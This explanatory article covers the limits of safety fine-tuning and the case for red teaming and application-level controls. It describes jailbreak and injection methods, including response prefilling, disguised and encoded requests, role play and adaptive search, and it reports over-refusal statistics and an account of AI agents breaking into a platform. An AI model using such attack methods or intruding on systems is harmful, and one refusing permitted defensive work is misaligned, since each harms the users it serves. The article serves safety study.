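# Why AI models need red teaming and application-level controls after safety fine-tuning

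## What are safety fine-tuning, red teaming and application-level controls?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies such as Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI turn these models into assistants that answer questions, write software and operate other programs. A model that can explain how a medicine works can often explain how to misuse it, so developers try to block the dangerous help and keep the rest.

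Safety fine-tuning trains a model further, on example answers or on preferences between answers, so that it declines harmful requests or handles them safely. Red teaming is an organized attempt, by people or programs, to make a model or product break its developer's rules, so that the developer can measure the weaknesses and fix them. An application-level control is any safeguard outside the model's trained refusals, such as a filter on what users send, a limit on the tools the model can use, an identity check, or staff who watch for abusive accounts.

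### Model, product and system

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants a chat assistant on its website. It rents a model from a developer, connects the model to its refill records, and writes a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the software places before every conversation. Customers ask the assistant about opening hours, refills, and whether they can take two cold remedies together.

Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, distinguish between the model, the product and the system, which people often conflate. The model is the trained network. The product is the application built on it, in this case the chat window with its instructions and record lookup. The system is the product in its surroundings, which here include the customers, the monitoring software, the engineers and the pharmacist who takes over the hard questions.

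Rules depend more on the product than on the model. Wang and colleagues note that a tool for novelists might reasonably allow content that a children's math tutor should not. The pharmacy may want every question about a child's dose to go to a pharmacist, and it certainly wants to keep customers from seeing each other's prescriptions. The company that trained the model probably doesn't know about the dosing rule, and it cannot know which records belong to which customer.

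A jailbreak is an input that gets a model or product to give help its safeguards should withhold, such as a customer's message that persuades the assistant to read out a neighbor's refill list. A universal jailbreak is a reusable trick that works on most of the harmful requests in a domain, though each study sets its own threshold for "most." In indirect prompt injection, an attacker, who need not be the customer, hides instructions in material the assistant reads. For example, instructions hidden in a supplier's leaflet could make the assistant recommend one brand to everybody after it reads the leaflet while looking up a product. A false refusal occurs when the assistant declines a request it should answer. For example, it might not tell a parent how much cough syrup is too much for a toddler because the question looks like talk of an overdose.

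Whether this should worry the pharmacy depends on its threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what they want, and what access, skill and budget they have. The pharmacy needs different defenses against a nosy neighbor with an ordinary account and a free evening than against a criminal group that wants the whole customer database.

### Training: pretraining, examples, preferences

Meta's release of Llama 2 in July 2023 shows the steps in order, and the company published them in unusual detail. The sequence of steps has changed much less since then than the models have. Llama 2 was a chat model that worked mostly in English, and its numbers are no guide to the models of 2026, many of which act through tools for hours at a time.

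Pretraining, the first stage of training, sets a model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes pretraining on 2 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) of publicly available text. The pretrained model will continue a scam letter as readily as a recipe. Meta deliberately left toxic text in the data, about 0.2% of documents according to one classifier, partly because models trained on less filtered data needed fewer safety examples later. As a result, Meta said, the pretrained model needed further safeguards before anyone deployed it.

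For the supervised safety examples, which come next, annotators wrote prompts they thought might draw out an unsafe answer, along with the safe and helpful answer the model should give. Meta stopped after a few thousand examples because by then the model's own safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's.

Meta then moved on to preference training, or reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators wrote risky prompts, read several of the model's answers to each and picked the safest. Meta used these choices to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers for safety, and then adjusted the language model toward answers with high scores. When asked for an email to scam someone out of $10,000, an early version of the chat model wrote one, while the later version refused. Meta also added a technique it called context distillation, in which it generated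 answers with a reminder to be safe in front of the prompt, then trained the model to give those answers without the reminder.

All of these steps change only the model's weights. The model's caution is stored in the same weights as its knowledge of grammar and chemistry, and there is no separate list of forbidden topics to inspect.

The training made the models safer. On a benchmark of toxic text, the share of toxic output from the largest model fell from 24.6% before fine-tuning to 0.01% after. Touvron and colleagues also trained six versions with increasing amounts of safety data, up to about 100,000 samples, alongside about 900,000 for helpfulness. The average safety score rose, the worst answers became rarer, and the average helpfulness score held steady. Meta scored these answers with its own reward models, which is weaker evidence than scoring by outside judges. False refusals also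 increased with the amount of safety data. They stayed rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but were much more common on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had chosen because they sounded dangerous, such as a request for the recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack.

### Red teaming: what the developer learns

Touvron and colleagues describe safety as a long-tail problem, in which a small number of unusual cases cause the harm. A good average score can hide these cases, so Meta had over 350 employees, contract workers and outside vendors look for them, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, law, civil rights and creative writing. Each person joined a group that focused on one kind of risk or one style of attack, wrote conversations meant to cause a violation, and rated how bad the result was on a five-point scale.

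One early finding was that some versions of the model would call a request inappropriate and then fulfill it anyway. An automatic check that looked only for disapproving phrases would have counted these responses as refusals.

Meta used the conversations to fine-tune the chat model and train the reward models, then had the testers attack the model again. Over several rounds, the number of successful attacks on the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour. Meta also replayed old attacks against each new version, which resisted 90% of them on average.

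That is real progress, but both figures have limits. About one in ten of the attacks that Meta already knew about, and had presumably trained against, still worked on the next version. The hourly rate depends on who is attacking and how hard they try, and two hours is not long for a motivated attacker. The count is also a poor measure of harm, because "violation" covered everything from criminal planning to medical advice without a proper disclaimer.

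The attack success rate, the usual summary number in this field, has a similar weakness. It is the share of attack attempts that obtain the forbidden help. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a team that makes one successful attempt and stops will report a rate of 100%. If the team adds 99 attempts that fail, it will report 1%, even though the model is just as vulnerable.

Red teaming is a test, though people often talk about it as a safeguard ("the model has been red-teamed"). It protects nobody until somebody acts on the findings. If the pharmacy's testers discover that the assistant will read out a neighbor's refills, and nobody reads their report, the next customer can still get that information. The developer can use the findings to retrain the model, change the software around it, or delay the release. A developer can also delay a release before testing is complete, as Meta did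 with the 34-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 because it had not had time to red-team it sufficiently.

The terms are easy to mix up partly because "red teaming" can mean both collecting training data and testing the finished model. In the paper's usage, Meta's annotators were also red teaming when they wrote risky prompts for the supervised examples. The link between finding a flaw and fixing it is easier to see in current practice. For example, OpenAI tested its GPT-6 Astra model, released in September 2026, against the jailbreaks found in earlier rounds to make sure that none of them worked again.

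### The software around the model

Touvron and colleagues wrote that their tests had not covered all scenarios and could not, and they told developers to test and tune for their own applications. Meta's companion manual for those developers, the *Responsible Use Guide* (2023), told them to expect that safeguards built by tuning "will not have perfect performance and may be subverted," even after rigorous design and testing. It advised adding further safeguards at the model's input and output. An input filter can block a request before it reaches the model, and an output filter can block a bad answer before it reaches the user.

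The simplest filter is a list of banned phrases. Meta noted that such lists can restrict a product unreasonably, since a term that is suggestive in one context is medical in another. In the guide, Meta preferred a safeguard classifier, a separate model that judges whether an input, an output or a whole exchange breaks a written policy. In December 2023, the company published one, Llama Guard, for anyone to use. Meta's *Introducing Purple Llama for Safe and Responsible AI Development* is more direct than the guide and recommends checking and filtering all inputs and outputs.

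Meta could only recommend application-level controls for Llama 2 because it was an open-weight model. Users could download the parameters, change them and run the model on their own servers, where Meta could not install a filter. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and can run its own filters on every request, regardless of which controls a customer, such as a pharmacy, adds.

Application-level controls change the software around a model without changing its weights. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair. Fable is available to the general public and has classifiers that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards in those fields and is available only to vetted users. A statement such as "the model refuses to write exploits" could therefore be true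 of one product and false of the other.

Software is also quicker to change than weights. When Anthropic tested the previous pair, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it found that the model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors had, and that it could improve on child safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that release reports that changes to the system prompt of its own chat product largely fixed the problems, and that the company was leaving the fix in training to future models. This order is sensible, but a system prompt only covers one product. A pharmacy that accessed the same model directly and wrote its own instructions would not get those changes.

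### Release and monitoring

Once developers decide to release an application, they can learn from how people use it. Meta advised them to give users a way to report bad answers, track how often users report them, and read samples of the model's output by hand. It also suggested setting consequences for people who repeatedly break the rules. For example, the pharmacy might notice that one account asked about forty different customers in a single night, which no single message would reveal.

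Monitoring, like red teaming, first gives the developer information. It protects people only after staff act on that information by closing the account, patching the filter or adding the case to the next round of training. Wang and colleagues argue that this is fast enough for many harms. If the damage builds up over many requests, a developer can tolerate some failures as long as it catches the abusers early. They acknowledge that this argument does not apply when a single answer could do catastrophic harm.

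By 2026 the large developers treated the whole sequence as routine. OpenAI describes a layered approach that starts with trained refusals, then adds system-level classifiers, then offline detection and disruption of threats. Security engineers call this defense in depth, which means using several safeguards so that one can stop what another misses. Some of OpenAI's newer classifiers are probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations instead of its text. The successor to Meta's *Responsible Use Guide*, updated for Llama 4, still separates safeguards in the model from safeguards in the system and now adds advice on agents.

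### Two meanings of "necessary"

These measures are common practice, but that doesn't show whether all of them are needed. The claim to test is that AI models need red teaming and application-level controls even after safety fine-tuning, and "need" can mean two things.

The claim that models need these controls may mean that training alone leaves too much risk. Evidence for this would be someone attacking the trained model without filters, under a believable threat model, and getting help that could contribute to serious harm. A count of violations supports the claim only if the violations are serious. The Llama 2 results partly support it, because testers were still getting violating responses every couple of hours after several rounds of repair. It is less clear how much of that output would have hurt anyone, and Meta reported only marginal findings from its weapons tests.

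Or it may mean that the later layers reduce the risk enough. OpenAI relies on this kind of judgment for its own releases. Its *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized." Attacks on the model alone can't show that they are. The evidence has to come from the same attacks on the finished product, with the safeguards on and then off, and from what real users manage to do after release. Someone also has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, which an experiment can't determine.

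Safety fine-tuning may leave too much risk, and adding filters may not reduce it enough if they miss the same requests that the model does. A developer would then have good reason to want more than training, but not to rely on filters for it. Red teaming doesn't lower risk by itself, but without it a developer could not tell whether training was enough or, if not, whether adding filters would reduce the risk enough.

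## Why does safety fine-tuning leave gaps?

In both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, the developer scores a model's output on a collection of prompts, then adjusts the weights to improve the average score. Many of the gaps come from the choice of prompts and from the averaging.

### What the developer optimizes

Let π(y | x) be the probability that a model gives answer y to prompt x. The model generates one token at a time, so π(y | x) is the product of the probabilities of each token in the answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it.

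For supervised training, the developer collects a dataset D of prompts with good answers and changes the weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

average of −log π(y | x), over the pairs (x, y) in D

The term −log π(y | x) is small when the model is likely to give the good answer y to the request x, and grows as that answer becomes less likely. If the good answer to a request for a scam email is a refusal, training makes the refusal more likely.

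For preference training, let r(x, y) be the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. The developer makes this quantity as large as possible:

average of r(x, y), over prompts x in D and the model's own answers y, minus λ × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the model's probabilities have changed from their values before this stage, and λ sets how heavily that change is penalized. The penalty keeps the model from producing strange text that happens to score well. A common alternative, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains on pairs of better and worse answers. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) lists both among the main approaches.

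Both quantities are averages over a sample of prompts, but attackers choose their prompts deliberately. Let h(x) be the probability that the model gives harmful help in answer to prompt x. Training lowers the average of h(x) over D, while an attacker wants the prompt with the largest h(x) among all those they can send, even if it is rare in ordinary use. A prompt unlike anything in D barely affects the training score, however badly the model handles it. Attackers can also send the same prompt repeatedly. If a prompt has a 1% chance of getting harmful help and the tries are independent, a hundred tries give a 63% chance of at least one success.

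*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, on 32 harmful requests that the developers already knew about from their own red teaming. GPT-4 complied with 3% of the requests when they were sent as written, and Claude complied with none. The researchers then tried 28 jailbreak methods. Most methods worked on fewer than half of the requests, but for every request, at least one method worked on each model.

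Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic response as a success without grading its accuracy, so the result shows that refusals failed, not that anyone would have got dangerous help. Both models are also long obsolete, but the gap between 3% and 100% on the same model and requests is still the clearest example of what an average can hide.

### Competing objectives

Wei and colleagues propose competing objectives as one reason attacks work on models trained to refuse harmful requests. Developers train the same set of weights to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and decline harmful requests. These aims usually agree, but an attacker can write a prompt for which refusing would mean doing badly at the other two.

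In a harmless example, a school tells an AI math tutor never to give away a solution, and a student asks it to check the layout of a worked answer by filling in the blanks. Most of the model's training favors doing what the student asks, and the school's rule is the only reason to refuse. OpenAI (2024) ran a similar test for the system card of its o1 model, in which users tried to trick a tutor into revealing answers. The older GPT-4o withheld the answer only 33% of the time when the rule was in the system message.

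To check that the conflict made the attacks succeed, Wei and colleagues replaced the conflicting instruction in one attack with a neutral one and kept the rest. GPT-4's compliance fell from 22% of requests to 6%, close to the 3% it complied with under no attack. When they reversed the instructions in another attack, compliance fell from 25% to zero.

The researchers trace the conflict to the preference-training formula, which penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. That penalty still applies during safety training, so the developer always trades some safety against fidelity to the starting model. A larger network trained with the same formula would face the same trade-off. This part of the argument is indirect, because the researchers worked from OpenAI's published description of an earlier model and could not inspect how either company had trained the models they tested.

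### Mismatched generalization

Their other proposed cause is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers a far wider range of text than safety training does, so a model can have abilities that no safety example covered. Suppose every example that taught the tutor to withhold answers was in English, and a student writes in Welsh. The model can read Welsh because its pretraining data included some, but it may solve the equation for the student because it never learned to apply the rule in Welsh.

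Greater capability can widen the gaps left by safety fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues found that some disguised requests worked on GPT-4 but not on GPT-3.5 Turbo, because only GPT-4 could read them. They argue that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. This also applies to a filter that uses a weaker model than the one it protects.

Training a model to resist one kind of attack can leave it vulnerable to others. In one study, every role-play attack failed on Claude v1.3, including some that worked well on GPT-4, and there was evidence that Anthropic had trained the model to refuse harmful role play. Claude also refused a harmless control question presented in the same role-play format. Other kinds of attack still worked on it. More recently, *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that techniques a model resists one at a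 time can succeed in combination.

Mismatch may also make a model too cautious. In OpenAI's standard tests, GPT-4o answered 91% of harmless text prompts but only 48% of harmless prompts that combined text with an image. The caution it learned from text may have carried over badly to images, but the two test sets differ and OpenAI does not explain the gap.

Neither mechanism is firmly established. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a prominent hypothesis and says the specific reasons for failure are insufficiently understood. The ablations by Wei and colleagues make competing objectives hard to dismiss as an explanation for the attacks they tested. Mismatched generalization is harder to test on a closed model, because outsiders can't see what its safety training covered.

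### Refusals a few words deep

With open-weight models, researchers can compare the network before and after safety training. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) does this for versions of Llama 2 and Google's Gemma with about 7 billion parameters. The researchers used 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories and had GPT-4 judge the answers.

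The refusals nearly always began with the same few words. Llama 2's chat version opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma's opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. So the researchers took the pretrained models, which had no safety training, and began their answers with a refusal. The share of harmful answers from the pretrained Llama 2 fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. For Gemma it fell from 85.4% to as low as 1.0%. Even without safety training, a model trained on enough ordinary text will usually continue "I apologize, but I cannot" with something harmless.

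Safety training can therefore take a shortcut by making the opening words of a refusal very likely and changing little else. To test whether this had happened, Qi and colleagues fed the same harmful answers, one token at a time, to the pretrained and safety-trained versions and measured how much their next-token predictions differed. The predictions differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less after that.

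The arithmetic shows why this can look safe. Let h be a harmful answer and h₁ its first token. Then

π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) × π(rest of h | x, h₁)

If training pushes the first factor down to one in a million, the product is tiny even if the second factor is still close to 1. Someone who only asks the question and reads the answer will see a refusal. But once something gets the model past h₁, most of the protection is gone. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2's chat version went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time, and when they supplied 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0%.

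Both training formulas allow the shortcut. In supervised training, D contains no answers that begin to comply and then refuse, because annotators don't write them. In preference training, the model learns from its own answers, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening for the reward model to penalize. Because the formula averages over answers as well as prompts, rare harmful openings have little effect on training, just as rare prompts do.

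Qi and colleagues proposed adding the missing cases to the training data. They built 256 "safety recovery" examples, each with a harmful instruction, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model trained on the refusal alone, and otherwise it trained to produce the refusal after between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary instructions with the model's original answers to preserve its usefulness. The table gives their measurements of the share of attempts that obtained harmful output from Llama 2 before and after this training.

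| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answer already begun, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Answer already begun, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Prompt text found by automated search | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling under varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The repair slightly lowered the model's score on a general test of helpfulness, where it won 49.5% of comparisons against a fixed rival model, down from 51.8%. The repair works best on the failure it was based on, and automated search still succeeded almost one time in five. Further fine-tuning on harmful examples could also still break the model. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can write the start of the model's answer, but a customer of a closed product can do so only if the developer offers the option, as Anthropic's programming interface did at the time.

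Later work supports this explanation and improves on the fix. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) finds that staged preference training suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as the standard method across three models, and that most of the advantage persisted between the 20th and the 100th token. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a harmful answer becomes easier to detect from the model's internal activations as it gets longer, at least when researchers read them at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model therefore has the information it needs to refuse partway through an answer, but shallow training doesn't teach it to use that information.

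### A theorem about prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, better training cannot remove the gaps altogether as long as any of the bad behavior remains.

They start with a function that gives every sentence a behavior score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). They then treat the model's output, before any prompt, as a mixture of two sources of text:

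P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

P₋ is the ill-behaved part, P₊ is the well-behaved part, and α is the weight of the bad part. Safety training can make α very small. The theorem needs three assumptions:

- α is greater than zero.
- The average score of P₋ is at most some negative number γ, whatever prompt comes before.
- P₋ stays distinguishable from P₊. On text drawn from P₋, the KL divergence between their predictions of the next sentence averages more than some β > 0, however long the text gets.

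Then for any small ε > 0 there is a prompt after which the whole model's average score is below γ + ε. In other words, the model behaves almost as badly as its worst part. A prompt of this many sentences is enough:

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

The proof tracks the odds that the text comes from P₋ rather than P₊. Each sentence that is typical of P₋ and untypical of P₊ multiplies these odds, on average, by at least e^β. A smaller α means that more sentences are needed before the bad part dominates, but the number grows only logarithmically. Suppose log(1/α) is 20, so that the bad part has a weight of about two in a billion, and take β = 5 and ε = 0.1. The formula gives 4.7, so five sentences are enough. Making the bad part a thousand times rarer adds about one and a half sentences. These values for α and β lie within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models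 on traits such as agreeableness.

The theorem's assumptions are stronger than they look. It requires the model to contain a component that stays bad after every possible prompt, whereas language models are only known to give some tiny probability to almost any sentence. Whether real models contain such a component is an open question that Wolf and colleagues leave to future work. Their experiments used a stand-in, a copy of the model that they had fine-tuned to behave badly. A Llama 2 chat model became disagreeable after a few sentences of the stand-in's text, which gives the theory some support but is still some way from a model giving competent help with a weapon.

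The theorem also guarantees only that a bad prompt exists, not that anyone can find it. The proof builds the prompt by sampling from P₋, which a real attacker can't access. An attacker with open weights could train a stand-in for P₋, as the researchers did, but anyone with just an ordinary account would have to search by trial and error. The theorem guarantees only one sentence of bad behavior, while a harmful project may need many correct steps in a row.

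The theorem doesn't cover filters, because it concerns a model with fixed weights that always answers. Wolf and colleagues do analyze a similar arrangement, in which software draws n answers and returns the best-behaved one, and they show that this lengthens the required prompt by only log(n)/β sentences. But that software must return one of the answers, while a real output filter can block them all. A product can also cap prompt length or close the account of someone who sends hundreds of odd prompts. This doesn't show that filters work, since a classifier is also a trained network that handles some inputs badly. The theorem gives a reason not to rely on the frozen model alone, but it doesn't establish which controls to add.

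### Training on attacks

The obvious reply to all of this is that developers can train better. If the trouble is that they optimize an average while the attacker picks the worst case, they can put the worst case into the formula. This is adversarial training:

minimize the average, over x in D, of the largest loss over x′ in A(x)

Here A(x) is the set of altered versions of x that an attacker might send. In practice, training alternates between an inner loop, which searches for an altered prompt that defeats the current model, and an outer loop, which updates the weights to resist that prompt. Meta's rounds of red teaming and retraining on Llama 2 were a slow version of this, with people searching for the prompts.

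The formula is right, but nobody can compute its inner maximum. The search finds the kinds of attacks it is designed to find, and the model becomes robust to those. Wang and colleagues point out that models hardened against single-message attacks have remained highly vulnerable to attacks spread over a conversation. They also cite the precedent of image recognition, where the attacker may change each pixel only slightly. That is a far simpler set of attacks than "anything a person can type," yet after more than ten years of work the best defenses still lose a lot of accuracy under attack, even on a standard set of tiny pictures.

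Adversarial training is also limited by the computation it requires, because every update needs a new search for adversarial inputs. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces this computation, but tests its method on language models that sort text into categories. It is still unknown whether the gain in robustness carries over to models that write answers.

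### Reasoning over a written policy

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes teaching the text of the company's policy directly to its o-series models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In ordinary preference training, the policy guides only the people or programs that label answers, and the model has to infer the rules from the labeled examples.

OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data. It then gives the model risky prompts along with the relevant part of the policy, and collects reasoning that cites the policy and answers that follow it. A judge model with access to the policy filters out the bad examples. OpenAI deletes the policy text from the remaining prompts and trains the model on these examples, so that it learns to recall the policy without seeing it in the prompt. OpenAI then trains the model with reinforcement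 learning, using the judge model to supply the reward.

A disguised request may not resemble anything in the safety data, which is a case of mismatched generalization, but a model that first works out what the request means can then apply the rule to that meaning. OpenAI's page shows o1 decoding an encoded message, recognizing it as a trick and declining.

On a set of requests that OpenAI designed to be hard, o1 avoided unsafe output 92% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o. False refusals did not rise, as o1 answered 94% of harmless questions that sound dangerous and GPT-4o answered 92%. In the tutoring test, o1 withheld the answer 95% of the time, compared with 33% for GPT-4o. These gains can't all be attributed to policy reasoning, because o1 was a more capable model and OpenAI had separately trained it to rank system instructions above a user's. o1 also did worse on one test of whether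 the model would avoid saying a forbidden phrase, scoring 70% to GPT-4o's 82%.

In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the results were better than he would have guessed. But he noted that the tests used jailbreaks designed for models that don't reason this way, and he expected new attacks aimed at the reasoning.

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) found that models trained to reason about safety still gave some unsafe answers, often after reasoning that looked sensible. The researchers trained six models, with half a billion to 14 billion parameters, on the reasoning of seven larger models. When they drew eight answers to each prompt, many of the prompts that had produced an unsafe answer produced safe ones more than half the time. The unsafe answers also resembled the original model's internal state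 more closely than the safe ones did, which suggests that the old behavior may have remained after training.

Pathmanathan and Huang used the randomness in a model's answers to reduce attack success by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks. They drew eight answers and kept the one least like the original model. An attacker can use the same randomness by asking again. Their student models are small and learned from other models' reasoning, so the size of the effect may not transfer to a leading developer's own models.

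### Scoring the answer instead of the request

Refusal training has a further weakness that reasoning alone doesn't fix. The model has to decide whether a request is acceptable, but the same request can come from a hobbyist or a criminal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, compares two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks. OpenAI's o3 model answered the neutrally worded one in full and flatly refused the one that sounded suspicious.

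Their alternative, which OpenAI built into GPT-5, scores the answer. One grader rates its safety, s, from 0 to 1, and another rates its helpfulness, h, from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

r = h × s

With made-up numbers, a complete and dangerous answer might score h = 1 for helpfulness and s = 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. An answer that explains the general idea, leaves out the operational detail and suggests a legitimate source might score h = 0.6 and s = 1, for the highest reward of the three, 0.6. Under the new policy, for instance, the model may describe in broad terms how car thieves work but may not coach a thief. Multiplying the scores also somewhat reduces the problem of competing objectives, because an answer with a safety score of zero gets no reward however helpful it is.

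Yuan and colleagues compared the methods on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. GPT-5's reasoning version was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and by 10 points on malicious ones. Those two models differ in many ways, so the researchers also trained a pair of models that differed only in the safety method. In that pair, GPT-5's method improved safety only on the unclear prompts. On malicious prompts, the two models were about equally safe overall, though the one trained with GPT-5's method was slightly less safe on requests about crime and gave much more helpful answers.

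The unsafe answers also became less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. If the concern is serious harm, this drop matters more than a small change in the number of violations.

Human reviewers who did not know OpenAI's policy rated 90% of GPT-5's answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior as safe, compared with 85% of o3's. About one GPT-5 answer in ten still looked unsafe to them, though some of those ratings reflect disagreement about what should count as unsafe. The larger limitation is that the prompts were a sample of what ChatGPT users ask, so the results measure average behavior well but are a poor guide to the worst case. A grader that sees only one exchange also cannot know who is asking or what they asked elsewhere.

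Researchers are now combining the two styles. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, leaves the boundary between answering and refusing unchanged, but adjusts the model's activations during generation so that refusals include an explanation and a constructive alternative.

### What still gets through

Results from 2026 suggest that safety training has narrowed some gaps much more than others, and that its effectiveness depends on the developer. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) finds that Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 almost completely resist requests disguised in fixed ways, but that automated attacks that adapt to the model's replies still succeed and newer versions are not always more robust. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) finds that disguised requests still work on all seven models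 tested, including the small open-weight Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

Mismatched generalization seems to be a gap that a well-funded developer can mostly close for the disguises it knows about. Training may not be the only reason, because the public versions of Fable also have classifiers in some fields. Smaller models remain vulnerable to tricks that have been public since 2023. Size alone may not explain the difference, since the seven-model comparison found no significant link between size and robustness, but seven models are too few to rule one out.

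Adaptive search is the harder problem. In adversarial training, the developer searches for attacks that make the model fail and trains the model to resist them. The developer stops searching when the budget runs out or the release date arrives, but an attacker can continue the search on the finished model.

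## What can a trained model not know about how it is being used?

Even if safety fine-tuning made a model refuse every request whose text showed it to be harmful, some misuse would still get through, because the text often doesn't show it. A model works from the system prompt, the conversation, and any files or search results the product adds. These usually don't show who typed the question, what that person asked yesterday from another account, or what they will do with the answer.

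### The argument from missing context

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, made this argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Their main example is a phishing email, which might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click a link, as many honest emails do. The harm is in the page behind the link, which the attacker never shows the model, so the model could be sure of refusing to write phishing emails only if it refused to write any emails at all.

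Similarly, a model that refused to write anything false would still summarize a true news story, and someone could turn the summary into disinformation by adding misleading framing afterward. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones.

A little arithmetic makes the logic clearer. If two people send the same text x, the model draws both answers from the same distribution π(y | x), so training can't make it help one and refuse the other. Training can only find the best policy for everyone who sends x. Let p be the share of those people who mean harm, b the benefit of a full answer to an honest user, and H the damage if an attacker gets it. Answering does more good than harm on average when

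(1 − p) × b > p × H

Suppose, for illustration, that b is 1, H is 10,000 and p is one in a thousand. The left side is 0.999 and the right side is 10, so the model should refuse, and the 999 honest people in every 1,000 get no answer. Now suppose the product can identify hospital staff, and only one in 100,000 of them is an attacker. The right side falls to 0.1 for them, so the model should answer. Better training on x could not achieve this, because x doesn't show whether the user is hospital staff.

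Instead of choosing between answering fully and refusing, the model can sometimes give a partial answer, as OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) also accepts that a limited answer may be safe and useful, even though identical wording cannot reveal different intentions. This works when the honest user doesn't need the dangerous detail.

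Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is narrower than their title suggests. They write mainly about misuse, say that red teaming and alignment are still useful, and accept that a model should refuse to produce sexual material involving children, which is harmful whoever asks. They first listed nonconsensual intimate images as another exception, then withdrew it because a model can't tell whether the person depicted consented. They add that developers may still reasonably refuse all nude images, because users lose far less than they would if all emails were refused (b is small in the formula).

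The same reasoning weakens their biology example. They argue that most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would be about ordinary laboratory work, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be sure of not helping. That is plausible for the routine questions, but a few others probably have hardly any innocent askers, so a model could refuse those with little loss to legitimate users.

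They prefer defenses at the places where attackers use a model's output, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. These are further from the model than most application-level controls. The argument from missing context supports controls that have information the model doesn't. It gives no reason to add an input filter that reads only the prompt, because such a filter has no more context than the model.

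### The professional and the attacker

In security work, honest users regularly need dangerous details. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face then found that leading models refused to help with critical defensive work, and switched to open-weight models. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) describe this case in *CyberDualEval*, which tests how well models separate defensive requests from dangerous ones.

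Researchers asked ten models for three kinds of help with each of 430 pieces of software with known flaws: explaining a flaw, demonstrating it, and turning it into a working attack. Security experts rated how far each demonstration would take someone toward a real attack. The researchers counted explanations and low-rated demonstrations as safe. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones.

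On a subset of 50 tasks, the researchers added a sentence about who was asking, such as a student with a lab assignment, a company's security engineer or a tester working for a client. Three of the five models barely changed their behavior. Claude Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request, but it complied with only 37.0% to 50.7% of safe requests, down from 53.4%. GPT-5.6 Terra's refusals of risky requests fell from 54.5% to as low as 20.8%. Anyone can type such a sentence, so it is hard to say what a model should do with it. The model has no proof of who the user is or whether they have permission to test the software. A product's account system could hold that proof, so that verified professionals get wider access.

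These results are limited evidence about trained refusals, because providers' filters and automatic switches to another model accounted for 99.5% of the closed models' recorded refusals. The test mostly measured controls outside the model, and those controls also had access only to the text.

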